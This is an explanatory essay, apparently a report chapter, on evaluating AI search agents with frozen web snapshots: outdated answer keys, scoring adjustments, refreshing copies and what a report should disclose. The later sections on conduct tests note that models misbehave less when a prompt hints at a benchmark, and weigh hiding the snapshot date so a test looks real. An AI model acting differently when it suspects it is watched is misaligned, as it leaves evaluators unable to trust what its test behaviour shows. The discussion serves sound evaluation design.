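The agent scores 18 points lower against today's answer key because the copy is out of date. For a test of search skill, 90% is the fair score, because the agent could only find what was in the copy. The loss equals the agent's accuracy on the changed questions times their share of the test, here 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so better agents lose more. An agent that matched only half the copy's answers would lose 10 points, and grading with today's key would shrink the gap between the two agents from 40 points to 32.

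The snapshot's key can also be unfair. Suppose another agent does equally well on the unchanged questions but gives the current answers from memory to 36 of the 40 changed ones. It scores 72% with the old key and 90% with today's. Evaluators can separate outdated answers from ordinary mistakes by marking with both keys and counting the answers that match only the old one.

Phan and Nguyen store the old and new answers for most of the questions whose answers changed. They also needed a rule for answers that contain both. Opus 5.5 named both provinces in 96% of its answers when reasoning was on and its system prompt gave the current date, and it almost always named the old one first. A program that read only the first name would have marked those answers as outdated.

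An answer key needs continual work to stay current. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes how the maintainers of FreshQA recheck the answers to its 600 questions every week, and notes that answers can still go out of date between checks. For another dataset, PAT-Questions, rerunning the database queries that produced the answers updates them.

*LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark for financial search agents, stores each question as fixed text, a program that fetches the answer from a professional data service, and a rule for matching an agent's answer to it. Running the programs daily produces a dated series of answer keys, so an evaluator could use the key from the snapshot date. This works well for a share price but not for a question such as whether a government should prepare for AI that can do remote work.

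A cruder option is to remove the 40 changed questions. The agent then scores 90% by either answer key, and the margin of error grows only from about 4.2 to 4.6 points. But someone has to look up all 200 answers to find the 40, and the remaining questions favor subjects that don't change, so a high score would no longer show that the agent copes with change. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could sensibly use only timeless multiple-choice questions because they were studying the effect of the date itself. Evaluators who remove questions should publish a list of them, since developers have used this kind of cleaning to drop tasks that were merely hard.

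### Newer pages

If evaluators use a snapshot taken after the model's training cutoff, the model won't remember events that are missing from the snapshot's pages. "Trust the search results" is then good advice for facts that change. But published cutoffs can be earlier than the real ones, partly because some may cover only the main phase of training.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends treating a model's release date as a strict upper limit on its knowledge, unless the company later adds newer facts to the system prompt, as Anthropic did for Opus 5. Fable 5.2 was on Anthropic's list of available models by 9 November 2026, so a mid-November snapshot would be safe. A test on 5 December would then have only three weeks of events to use for forecasting questions.

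Forecasting companies have to collect pages before they know which ones they will need. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* reports saving 10,000 to 20,000 addresses for each question at the time of the forecast. It also reports that models' training cutoffs are usually 6 to 12 months old, which limits how far back a fair test can go.

Evaluators can instead refresh the copy regularly. Goel and colleagues plan to keep updating the articles and questions in *FUTURESIM* for new models, and *LiveBrowseComp* draws its questions from the previous 90 days. To compare scores from before and after a refresh, an evaluator can run the same model on both copies. If that model scores 70% on the old copy and 64% on the new one, a later model's 71% on the new copy corresponds to roughly 77% on the old, assuming the refresh affects both models equally.

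The remaining check is to run a harmless sample of the test on both the frozen and the live web. AI in Testing Daily advises software teams to do this to tell whether a changed result comes from their own program or from the web. An evaluator could use read-only questions and a model already on the market. The live run needs supervision, isn't repeatable, and doesn't work for tests that ask a model to forecast past events.

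The gap between an AI's scores on the frozen copy and the live web combines the effects of outdated pages and missing ones. Asking two kinds of question helps to separate these effects, as in this invented example.

| Question | Live web | Frozen web | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As of the snapshot date | 86% | 80% | 6 points |
| As of today | 84% | 60% | 24 points |

The as-of questions have the same answers on both versions of the web, so their six-point gap comes mostly from missing pages and different search rankings. The other 18 points are a reasonable estimate of the effect of age if missing pages affect both kinds of question about equally.

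### Announcing the age or hiding it

Some of these remedies work against each other. Telling the model that the web is a year old makes it less likely to draw false conclusions about the present, but also gives it good reason to suspect a test. Setting every clock back without telling the model makes the setting look more natural, but the model will then state year-old facts as current.

In a test of search skill, it is better to tell the agent the snapshot's date. The test is meant to show whether the agent can find and combine information, and an agent that suspects a test still has to find the page. It is better still to ask for the answer as of that date and mark it against the snapshot's answer key. The exception is a test of whether the agent notices stale evidence unprompted, because announcing the date would give away the answer.

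A forecasting test should give the snapshot date as the date of the forecast and keep everything else in the test consistent with that date. The model may still guess that the outcome is already known, but this does little harm if the question resolved after the model's training cutoff.

Conduct is the hardest thing to test with an old copy, because a single line mentioning a benchmark can greatly reduce a model's misbehavior. Hiding the date is reasonable when the model's training data ends before the snapshot. It probably won't work with Fable 5.2 and pages from December 2025, since the model can notice that half a year of events is missing. Using a copy saved last week and giving the true date would work better, because it leaves almost no gap to announce or hide. A later model will need a newer copy.

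Conduct tests that have to use older pages may be able to warn the model truthfully without mentioning a test, using a line such as "search uses a stored index, and some pages may be out of date." A model could encounter this situation in ordinary work, since OpenAI already sells a search option that uses stored pages. A search that returns nothing from the past year would still look odd, and nobody seems to have measured how models react to this wording. An evaluator could do so by running the same scenario with and without the line.

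### What a report should disclose

A reader needs the four dates, the share of requests that the copy couldn't serve, and the date of the answer key. Reporting these for the worked case takes only a few lines. The request counts are invented, and the scores come from the grading example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training cutoff | June 2026, from Anthropic |
| Snapshot date | 5 December 2025, with no pages replaced since |
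| Stated date | 5 December 2025, in the system prompt and on the clock |
| Actual date | 5 December 2026 |
| Requests the copy could not answer | 60 of 500 page requests (12%), spread over 45 of 200 tasks |
| Answer key | 5 December 2025: 90%. On the key for 5 December 2026: 72% |

The number of affected tasks is worth reporting because 60 failed requests in one task would affect the score very differently from 60 spread over 45 tasks. Evaluators have to record failed requests and page dates during the run, since a stored search may not provide this information later.

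Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used evaluation software packages and found that none fixes the date the model is told by default or records it with the results. They also checked 16 papers that used models whose software inserts the current date. Of these, 13 named the computer chip used, but none gave the date.

Benchmarks also have no common rule for where to put the present date. Of the ten earlier datasets Phan and Nguyen compared, some give the model a date in the system prompt, the user's prompt or worked examples, and others give none.

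No published standard seems to require the whole list, but researchers have recommended parts of it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise removing the date from the prompt where possible, and otherwise fixing and reporting it. Xian and colleagues argue that work with agents should always include the key settings of the agents' tools, which would cover a snapshot date. Goel and colleagues already publish the period their articles cover, the number of news sources, the simulated dates and the period in which the questions resolve.
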